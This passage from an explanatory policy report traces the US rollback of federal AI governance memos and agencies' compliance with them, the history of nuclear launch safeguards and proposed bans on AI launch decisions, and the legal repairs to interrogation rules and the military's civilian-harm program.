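Agencies without an extension or a waiver had to follow M-24-10's practices or stop using the AI by a deadline that passed four months before Vought replaced the memo. The new memo gave agencies another 365 days. The interruption was therefore greater than a comparison of the two texts suggests, because even the practices that the new memo kept were no longer due for a year.

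For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most progress. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department had one high-impact system, a tool for removing personal information, and reported that it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the requirements.

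Other agencies' claims did not match their own inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact entries had no information about an appeal process. The General Services Administration reported no terminations for noncompliance, though its inventory did not sort systems by risk.

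Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. Several of these departments make decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Homeland Security, for instance, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited that department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because agencies had known the date for a year. Without a public update, outsiders cannot tell whether a department applied the safeguards or skipped them.

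FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that the Energy Department did not even class as high-impact. Reclassification was more common. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot products at another laboratory out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant has little in common with medical diagnosis, which is also classed as high-impact. But reclassification exempts a system from every minimum practice, while a waiver can cover just one, so the number of waivers is a poor guide to how many systems are exempt from the rules.

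Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, saw the overlap between the two memos as a sign of wide support for guardrails. Anex-Ries found the delays in 2026 more worrying because agencies had been working on much the same practices since March 2024. The practices had enough support for two opposed administrations to put them in writing, but some departments still hadn't finished them after two years.

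### The national security framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, was Biden's guidance on military and intelligence uses of AI. It too carried out an instruction in Order 14110. The memorandum warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI with responsible speed. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to let the government test their most advanced models.

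The detailed limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). DataGuidance, a legal research service, described it as the national security counterpart to M-24-10, although M-24-10 had no list of banned uses. The framework's list barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The list also required a human in the loop for the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

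Agencies could pursue high-impact uses, a category below the banned uses, if they followed minimum practices. These practices covered risk assessment, monitoring and training, according to a summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

NSM-25 and the framework stayed in place for more than 16 months after Trump revoked Order 14110, but they may have been losing influence before he withdrew them. When Vought pointed agencies to existing policies on national security systems in April 2025, he gave three examples, including Directive 3000.09, and mentioned neither NSM-25 nor the framework. His list was not meant to be complete, so the omission is only weak evidence.

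Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, then withdrew NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly refers to it. The bans, the high-impact category and the government-wide minimum practices all lapsed that day. Some of the banned conduct remained illegal under the Constitution and other laws. The requirement for trained staff to oversee casualty estimates had no obvious backing in statute.

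The White House replaced these limits with four broad policies: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption and adaptation are meant to get commercial AI into use quickly. Assurance requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", along with testing and contract terms that stop vendors from switching systems off. Accountability forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

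NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." An operator could satisfy that definition by correcting a mistake after the machine had acted. The memorandum does not require approval beforehand, and it mentions "human oversight" only once, in a complaint about competitors who neglect it.

Many of the specifics were to come later. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for sensitive government computer systems, had 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. A classified annex was due the same day, and standard testing methods were due for White House review by October 3. The governance policy was supposed to be consistent with Vought's civilian memo where appropriate, so it could bring back impact assessments, independent review and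 waivers.

Like the update to Directive 3000.09, the governance policy had not clearly been made public by early December 2026, though officials may have issued it without publishing it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets out how the committee works and the cybersecurity rules for the same systems, but those rules protect the systems from intruders and do not determine which decisions the systems may make.

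The lapse may have been less complete inside agencies. NSPM-11 directs them to update their own policies after the new guidance arrives, so rules an agency wrote to carry out the framework could have stayed in force over the summer, unless officials counted those as "associated guidance" too. Staff who had learned to run risk assessments could also have kept running them. No public inventory shows whether they did, because the Pentagon does not have to list its individual AI uses and intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

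### The administration's reasons and its critics

Besides complaining of "undue bureaucracy", the administration said in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

The fact sheet did not identify the mandates. The most likely candidates are the passages on civil rights and discrimination, since Vought had cut similar duties from the civilian memo. The vendor complaint reflects a real problem, because a military that relies on one supplier's model is vulnerable if the supplier fails or objects. But agencies could have addressed that by buying from several companies while keeping the list of banned uses.

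The bureaucracy complaint is the strongest of the three. Impact assessments and independent reviews take time, and an analyst may wait months for a work chatbot that is worse than the commercial one they use at home. The administration did not publish an estimate of the delay the framework had caused, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm the framework was meant to prevent.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected mainly to the loss of detail. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that the framework had given agencies concrete steps for protecting rights, while NSPM-11 tells them to respect rights with little guidance on how. EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. A presidential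 memorandum cannot remove those protections, but a careless official might apply it as if it could.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Two specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations were less alarmed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, read the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, found "more continuity than change" in actual policy and welcomed the emphasis on a human chain of command, which experts from both parties had supported for years.

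Horowitz is right about the principles, since both administrations wanted commanders to answer for what AI does. But EPIC is right about the procedures, because the 2024 framework also listed forbidden uses and set out what officials were to do before starting a risky one. Without such instructions, a commander who is responsible for the result still has a reason to be careful, but may learn which precautions were needed only after something has gone wrong.

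Horowitz doubted that people would trust this White House to enforce a policy built on accountability, given its view of executive power. Nguyen asked whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to pay for independent evaluation.

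### Why withdrawal was so easy

The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency can change or repeal an interpretive rule, which explains how it reads existing law, without seeking public comment. The Labor Department had advised in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, but in 2010 it withdrew the advice and took the opposite view without seeking comment. An appeals court held that the department could not reverse a settled interpretation that way. The Supreme Court disagreed because agencies can issue interpretive rules without public comment, and the same procedure applies to changing or repealing them.

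By the same logic, OMB's public consultation on M-24-10 gave the memo no extra legal protection. Because OMB had consulted by choice, Vought did not have to consult again. His memo also states that it creates no rights for the public, and NSPM-11 has a similar clause. The president's memoranda are even harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

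Withdrawing a regulation takes more justification than withdrawing guidance, because the agency has to examine the evidence and explain its choice. In 1981 the Reagan administration rescinded a rule that would have required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that the rule would save few lives because manufacturers would mostly choose automatic belts and drivers would detach them. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary because the agency's objection was to the belts, yet it had not considered requiring airbags instead.

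*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) limits how much explanation courts can demand when an agency changes its policy. After years of tolerating isolated swearwords in broadcasts, the Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even one as potentially indecent, and the Supreme Court upheld the change. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better. It must explain more fully if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if the change harms people who relied on the old policy.

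If OMB had put M-24-10's practices in a regulation that outsiders could enforce, Vought would have had to explain why he was dropping the notice to people harmed by AI decisions. A court might have asked whether he had considered a narrower change, such as an exemption for fraud investigations. He could still have won with a decent explanation, so a regulation would mainly have delayed the change and led to a public argument about it. The delay might have been short, because the requirement to take public comment has an exception for rules on agency management, which could cover the government's use of its own software.

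### How unusual the withdrawals were

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied how long executive orders issued from 1937 to 2013 lasted. Some orders were still in force when the data ended, so a simple average of lifespans would mislead. Thrower instead used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order still in force will end in the next period. She found that an order's longevity depends on the politics both when it is signed and afterwards. An order is at greater risk when the sitting president is ideologically further from the one who signed it.

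Executive Order 14110 was at risk of being revoked from the moment Trump won the election, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it. By Lowande and Poznansky's figures, an ordinary order has about a 15.5% risk of being revoked in the next term when the presidency changes parties, but the risk is probably higher for an order that the winning party has campaigned against.

The withdrawals of Order 14110, M-24-10 and NSM-25 were linked. One president's views lay behind all three, and both sets of guidance came from the order he had revoked first. At 15.5% each, the chance of losing all three would be about 0.4% if the withdrawals were independent, but 15.5% if a successor who rejects one will reject the rest. The comparison is rough because both studies count executive orders, not memos.

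M-24-10 and NSM-25 were both revoked, but ten of M-24-10's 15 practices reappeared at once and the framework's bans did not, a difference that a count of revocations would miss. The statute requiring a memo for civilian agencies probably helped the practices survive, but it cannot explain why Vought kept so many. Civilian agencies had also spent a year building the offices and procedures that the practices needed, and rules on benefits and medical software were under less pressure from military competition.

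An earlier AI order has lasted much longer. In December 2020 Trump signed Order 13960, which set principles for agencies' use of AI and required them to list their uses. Biden could have revoked it but never did. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to develop further safeguards in line with the principles of Order 13960 and two of Biden's orders, including 14110. Vought kept nearly the same sentence, including the reference to Order 13960, but removed the references to both of Biden's orders.

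## Human control of nuclear weapons

The national security framework that Trump withdrew in June 2026 had required a human in the loop for the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. That rule lasted about 19 months. Other restraints on nuclear weapons are much older. Leaders follow a custom of not using them, and no country has used one in war since August 1945. Procedures forbid anyone from handling them alone, and coded locks stop anyone without the code from arming them. Since 1946, US law has also limited who may hold them.

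The procedures and locks on nuclear weapons do very little to restrain the president. No Cabinet member can block an order to launch (Jacobson, 2018, *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*). The safeguards are meant to stop everyone else, but they must also let a genuine order through within minutes. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem, because the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. A safeguard that makes an unauthorized launch harder may also delay an authorized one.

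### Two people and a coded lock

Blair (2015), a former launch officer, describes the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or the equipment that controls them. The Minuteman has been the main US land-based missile since the 1960s. In its underground launch centers, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

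Suppose one officer in 10,000 would try to launch without orders. If the Air Force pairs officers at random, one crew in 100 million would have two such officers. But if one officer falls asleep, the other could overpower the sleeper or rig the second key, and the risk rises back toward one in 10,000.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the correct code, even if the people responsible for the weapon are not alert.

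By the time Kennedy took office, the United States had placed nuclear weapons across Western Europe, including some on allied aircraft. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had inspected NATO sites in late 1960 and recommended electronic locks on the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, US officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. Kennedy also wondered whether US control of the weapons assigned to allies was strict enough to be legal. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way.

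On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) had a memo attached from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, listing four things a lock might do:

- stop a psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a war
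- keep a seized weapon from working

Wiesner expected the available equipment to be "probably decisive" against individuals and to deter troops. It could not fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

The cheapest of Wiesner's five options cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest option, which cost $23.4 million and also covered US forces in Europe and aircraft on nearby carriers. Wiesner estimated that technicians could finish the work by August 1964.

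Who could fire a locked weapon depended on who held the number that opened the lock. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, and that if that officer had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before. The lock restricted use only if someone decided to keep the number from the people with the weapon and kept to that decision.

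The order also left out the missiles based in the United States. The Joint Committee supported Kennedy but warned against putting locks on every weapon before anyone had experience with them. In August 1963, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. On November 13, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of how the locks would work.

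### Launch codes set to zero

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, set the codes for the locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and told the crews. Bruce Blair, who knew this from serving as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, wrote that SAC worried less about a rogue crew than about a lock interfering with a wartime launch. When Blair asked Robert McNamara about the locks in January 2004, McNamara, who had been defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, still believed that they had protected the missiles since the 1960s.

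The Air Force denied this in a document prepared for Congress, which became public in January 2014, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command.

Blair replied in 2015 by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows the panel with its eight code wheels at zero and instructs crews to keep them there "under normal conditions". The launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch to enable the missiles, with no step for entering a different code first. That step first appears in the March 1978 manual.

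SAC had replaced the panels in 1977. Its official history for that year, which Blair quotes, explains that SAC had to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from them. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

Blair has the stronger case. SAC could not have removed the code from the launch centers in 1977 unless it had been there before, and his manuals support his memory of his own service. The Air Force could still be right in the narrow sense that nobody ever launched a Minuteman in war, but its denial also covered enabling, and the checklist supports Blair on that point.

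It is less clear that SAC disobeyed an order. Kennedy's 1962 memorandum applied to weapons in NATO commands, and the Pentagon had not yet decided about the Minuteman in August 1963. McNamara evidently thought he had later settled the matter. If he had, SAC installed the required hardware but defeated its purpose by choosing a code that every crew knew.

*The secret code is 00000000*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, offers the more innocent explanation that the locks were meant to stop enemies or allies from capturing weapons and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". On this account, a trivial code in a guarded silo was no surprise. This explanation fits the Minuteman better than the weapons in Europe. Wiesner's memo for the White House had listed unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" among the dangers.

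SAC introduced the real codes 15 years after Kennedy's order, to save money. It wanted fewer missile crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap on duty. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on shift all along in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had tolerated it. Once SAC officially permitted the naps, it needed a lock that worked.

SAC's priorities also affected what a president could realistically decide. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, said that US policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks before responding, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted." Blair (2014) quotes him as saying that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. The rules still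 required the president to give the order, but the planners had made waiting so dangerous that the president had little chance to choose it.

Violations continued after the Cold War. The Air Force recorded nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were equipment failures, but some were intentional breaches of safety rules.

### The nuclear taboo

No US president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, and locks on the weapons cannot explain why. Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint, but the United States also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that the country was restrained by a taboo, meaning a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and not merely unwise.

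Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo through the records of US decisions. In 1945 few officials questioned using the bomb. By 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was complaining about the taboo and wanted to remove it, which suggests that it was already constraining him. In 1991 George H. W. Bush's advisers gave little serious consideration to using nuclear weapons. On this account the norm began as outside pressure on leaders and gradually became part of how they thought.

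The norm is unwritten, and any president could end it with one order, yet it has lasted through 14 changes of president. If each new president had a 30% chance of breaking it, as in the first section's invented example, the chance of it lasting this long would be less than 1%. But most presidents never fought a war in which a nuclear strike looked useful, so the norm has been seriously tested far fewer than 14 times.

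Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested public support for the nuclear taboo in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. In the story, the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied the odds of success between groups. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of working, but slightly more than half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

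If people thought nuclear use was unthinkable, they should not have changed their answer when the alternative became less reliable. Many of those who opposed the nuclear strike feared it would set a precedent that might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Their opposition rested on the consequences they expected, which they could judge differently in another war.

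Sagan and Valentino gave another representative US sample a much harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can push on to Tehran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad.

| Version of the scenario | Share preferring to bomb the city |
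|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 Iranian civilians killed | About 56% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilians killed | About 48% |
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | About 67% |
| Nuclear strike, with a negotiated peace as the alternative | About 40% |

Around 59% said they would approve of the strike if the president ordered it, even with 2 million dead. The comparison between the nuclear and conventional attacks that each killed 100,000 people comes closest to isolating the taboo. Support was about 11 percentage points lower for the nuclear attack, so respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but it was much too weak to produce a majority against the bombing.

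Defenders of the nuclear taboo have two good replies. First, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran scenario in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found less support for the strike when the survey prompted people to think about the laws of war. Second, a president would normally hear from lawyers and allies before deciding, unlike someone answering an online survey.

The other reply is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied Cold War war games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and officers who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. This evidence is closer to Tannenwald's claim, which rests mostly on what officials thought and said. However, the players might have chosen differently in a real crisis, and their reluctance may have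 come from prudence as much as morality.

If the taboo survives mainly among officials, it depends on who holds office, and the surveys give little reason to expect voters to punish a president who broke it. Tannenwald herself was worried by 2018, when she published *The Great Unraveling*, an essay on the norms of nuclear restraint.

### AI and the decision to launch

Militaries considered automating nuclear retaliation long before modern AI. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet planners in the 1980s considered a fully automatic system that would strike back if an attack killed the leadership. They instead built a version called Perimeter, which kept humans in control but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, far down the chain of command.

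The United States set out its position on AI in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of the administration's nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted by ExecutiveGov. The United States, Britain and France made nearly the same promise that year in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain separately pledged to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

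Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement contained no definitions and no means of checking compliance, but it included China, which had not joined the 2022 promise. Russia did not join either the 2022 promise or the Lima statement.

A month later Congress added a statement of policy, section 1638, to the defense act for fiscal year 2025. The section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves the final say over using nuclear weapons to people. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

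| Commitment or proposal | What it covers | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | US officials, as Biden administration policy | Not law; a later administration can depart from it |
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Nearly the same actions, in all three countries | The three governments, politically | No end date and no legal force |
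| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The two governments, politically | No legal force; Biden has left office |
| National security framework, 2024 | Human in the loop for the president's nuclear decisions | US national security agencies | Withdrawn on June 5, 2026 |
| Defense act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons | The US government, as a statement of policy without penalties | In force |
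| Senate committee ban, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | The Pentagon | Not law |

Section 1638 is therefore the only item in the table that is US law. Trump rescinded the framework, but a president cannot rescind Section 1638. The law does not, however, give anyone an obvious way to sue or punish an official who ignores it.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules since 2023. The bipartisan *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have barred the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It did not pass. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (March 2026) proposed a ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, on the grounds that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide".

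The version that went furthest began with a bill from Senators Coons and Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the secretary of defense from using AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allowed it. A deputy secretary could not waive the ban for urgent military need. The bill's many exceptions for other weapons, such as supervised defenses against incoming missiles, apply to its review and oversight rules, not to this ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text also covers the decision to detonate a nuclear weapon.

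This ban is narrower in one respect than the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It covers only the president's decision itself, while the review also covered actions that inform the decision, such as judging whether a radar signal is a real attack. The committee's text also leaves out AI that picks nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned, as the Arms Control Association noted.

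Warnings matter because a president with a few minutes to decide may have little else to go on. Suppose that on any given day the chance of a real attack is one in a million, and the chance that a warning system gives a false alarm is one in 10,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. A person who knows this will look for other evidence before acting. If AI software filters that evidence and presents its conclusion as near certain, the president may approve a launch that its output has in effect already determined. Such a launch would comply with the Senate's ban. The pressure on the president would be much like the pressure Butler described, which SAC created without any AI.

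The ban was still only a proposal in December 2026, because the defense act for fiscal year 2027 had not yet become law.

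## US military rules on interrogation and civilian harm

Few leaders have openly wanted to get rid of the restraints on nuclear weapons, but some have wanted to get rid of two other US military restraints. After September 2001, the George W. Bush administration wanted interrogators to go further than the law allowed. From 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back a program for protecting civilians that Congress had partly written into law.

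### How officials got round the ban on torture

In 2001, several US laws and treaties already banned torture. The United States had ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994 and made torture abroad a federal crime the same year. Military law punished soldiers who assaulted or mistreated prisoners. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions forbade cruel and humiliating treatment in wars that are not between states, and the War Crimes Act made violating it a federal crime. The Army's interrogation manual, FM 34-52, listed 17 approved approaches, such as flattery and offering incentives, and ruled out force. But the manual was only doctrine, so the secretary of defense could approve other methods.

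President Bush first replaced the binding Geneva protections for al-Qaeda and Taliban prisoners with guidance. On February 7, 2002, he determined that Common Article 3 did not cover these prisoners. He still told the armed forces to treat them humanely, but as a matter of policy, and to follow the principles of the Geneva Conventions only as far as "military necessity" allowed.

Only Congress could repeal the torture statute, which covers "severe" pain, so Justice Department lawyers reinterpreted it. In a memo of August 1, 2002, signed by Jay Bybee and written largely by John Yoo, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". Bybee and Yoo borrowed the phrase from laws on emergency medical benefits. They added that Congress could not limit how a president interrogated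 enemies in wartime. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding, so an interrogator who relied on one was unlikely to be prosecuted.

That memo was for the CIA. In October 2002 the commander at Guantánamo Bay asked the Pentagon to approve interrogation methods that were not in the Army's manual, grouped into three categories of increasing harshness. The second category included stress positions, forced nudity, 20-hour interrogations and exploiting prisoners' fear of dogs. The third included using a wet towel and dripping water to make prisoners believe they were suffocating.

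The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) describes what happened next. Lawyers for the military services objected in November and asked for a fuller review. Captain Jane Dalton, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began one, but the chairman told her to stop because the Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes, did not want it to go ahead. On December 2, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of the request, including the nudity and the dogs. From the third category he approved only light physical contact, such as grabbing and poking.

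Alberto Mora, the Navy's top civilian lawyer, learned of the methods about two weeks later from Navy investigators. On January 15, 2003, he told Haynes that he would sign a memo that day calling them possible torture unless Rumsfeld withdrew them. Rumsfeld withdrew the methods within hours.

Rumsfeld then set up a working group to study the question, and Yoo wrote an opinion for the group that was much like the 2002 memo. The services' senior uniformed lawyers objected in writing, warning that interrogators could face criminal charges and that enemies might treat captured Americans the same way. The group's leaders treated Yoo's opinion as settled law and finished their report without telling Mora. On April 16 Rumsfeld approved 24 methods for Guantánamo, including isolation and changes to prisoners' sleep schedules.

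The lawyers had some lasting effect, because the April list left out nudity, dogs and stress positions. But they had no veto, and the December methods had already spread. The committee traced these methods to Afghanistan and then to Iraq, where photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison became public in April 2004. The Justice Department withdrew the Bybee memo that June, after it leaked. Military courts convicted 11 soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but nobody who had written or approved the policies faced charges. The torture statute stayed in force throughout.

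### The repairs

Congress and President Obama then closed the gaps in three stages.

| Measure | What it required | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Detainee Treatment Act, December 2005 | No cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any agency; only methods in the Army Field Manual for prisoners in Pentagon custody | The CIA did not have to follow the manual |
| Executive Order 13491, January 2009 | Only the manual's methods, for every agency, in armed conflict | A later president could revoke it |
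| Defense act for fiscal year 2016, section 1045 | The same limit, as a statute | The Pentagon writes the manual; the FBI and other law enforcement agencies may use their own non-coercive methods |

Under the 2005 act, a secretary of defense could no longer approve an interrogation method that was not listed in the manual without changing the manual. In 2006 the Army issued a new manual, FM 2-22.3, which explicitly banned waterboarding, hooding and the use of dogs.

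A list of permitted methods is also much harder to reinterpret than a ban on "severe" pain, because lawyers can argue at length about how much pain is severe but not about whether the manual lists waterboarding.

Bush signed the 2005 act with a statement that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief, which left room for the argument Yoo had made. In March 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have applied the manual to the CIA. On his second full day in office, Obama ordered the CIA to follow the manual and told officials not to rely on the Bush-era legal opinions about interrogation. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78–21 for the amendment, led by John McCain and Dianne Feinstein, that became section 1045.

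Section 1045 also requires the secretary of defense to review the manual regularly and make sure that its methods do not involve force or the threat of force. The Pentagon must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect, so nobody could lawfully approve harsher methods in secret, as Rumsfeld did in December 2002.

### A president who wanted waterboarding back

Donald Trump said at a Republican debate in February 2016 that he would bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding". After critics pointed out that officers would have to refuse such orders, he said he would not ask them to break the law but wanted the law changed.

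After winning the election, Trump met James Mattis, the retired Marine general he was about to nominate as defense secretary. Trump told the New York Times that Mattis had said he never found torture useful and preferred cigarettes and beer, and that this answer had impressed him. In January 2017 newspapers published a draft executive order that would have revoked Obama's order and directed officials to consider reopening CIA prisons. The White House disowned it. That week Trump told ABC News that he believed torture worked. He then said at a press conference that Mattis disagreed and "will override", because Trump was giving him that power.

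Mattis's opposition best explains what happened in January 2017, because Trump himself gave it as the reason. But it was one man's opinion, and Mattis left office at the end of 2018. Trump had two more years with other defense secretaries, and the government did not return to waterboarding. The statute was still in force, and McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had responded to the draft order by saying that "the law is the law". To get around the statute, a willing secretary would have had to publish a new manual that somehow allowed force while meeting the requirement to exclude it, or the Justice Department would have had to revive Yoo's claim that Congress cannot bind a wartime president.

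So both mattered, and the statute probably mattered more as time passed. But the United States was taking few new prisoners by then, and no attack like that of September 2001 had put officials under pressure. Section 1045 has not yet been tested under the conditions in which the earlier law failed.

In *Norm Regress* (2009), the political scientist Ryder McKeown uses the Bush years to explain how an established norm can weaken. He reverses the usual account of how norms grow, in which campaigners promote them, governments adopt them, and people eventually stop questioning them. Officials he calls norm revisionists first challenged the torture ban in private. After the memos became public, they and their supporters defended the methods openly, and torture became a policy that respectable people could support or oppose.

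Trump's 2016 campaign fits this account, since he promised torture and won. So does an early 2017 Pew Research Center poll, in which 48% of Americans said torture was acceptable in some circumstances and 49% said it never was. But McKeown's subtitle, which refers to the "slow death" of the norm, now looks too gloomy. The law behind the ban became stricter while public belief in the ban weakened, so the law did not depend on everyone believing in it.

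### The civilian harm program

US law also requires the military to have a policy on civilian casualties. The laws of war oblige commanders to take precautions to protect civilians, but for years the Pentagon had no department-wide system for learning from its mistakes. In the defense act for fiscal year 2019, Congress told the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a civilian casualty policy. The Pentagon released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, after press investigations of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025.

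Congress then required the secretary of defense to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff, collects data and advises commands. The Pentagon's Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, turned the plan into standing policy. The secretary could drop the plan at will and could rewrite the instruction, though the 2019 act still required a policy with specified contents, but only Congress could abolish the center.

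Staff in the regional commands mapped where civilians lived and which services they depended on. Some served as a "red team" that challenged planned strikes, and others assessed reports of civilian deaths afterwards.

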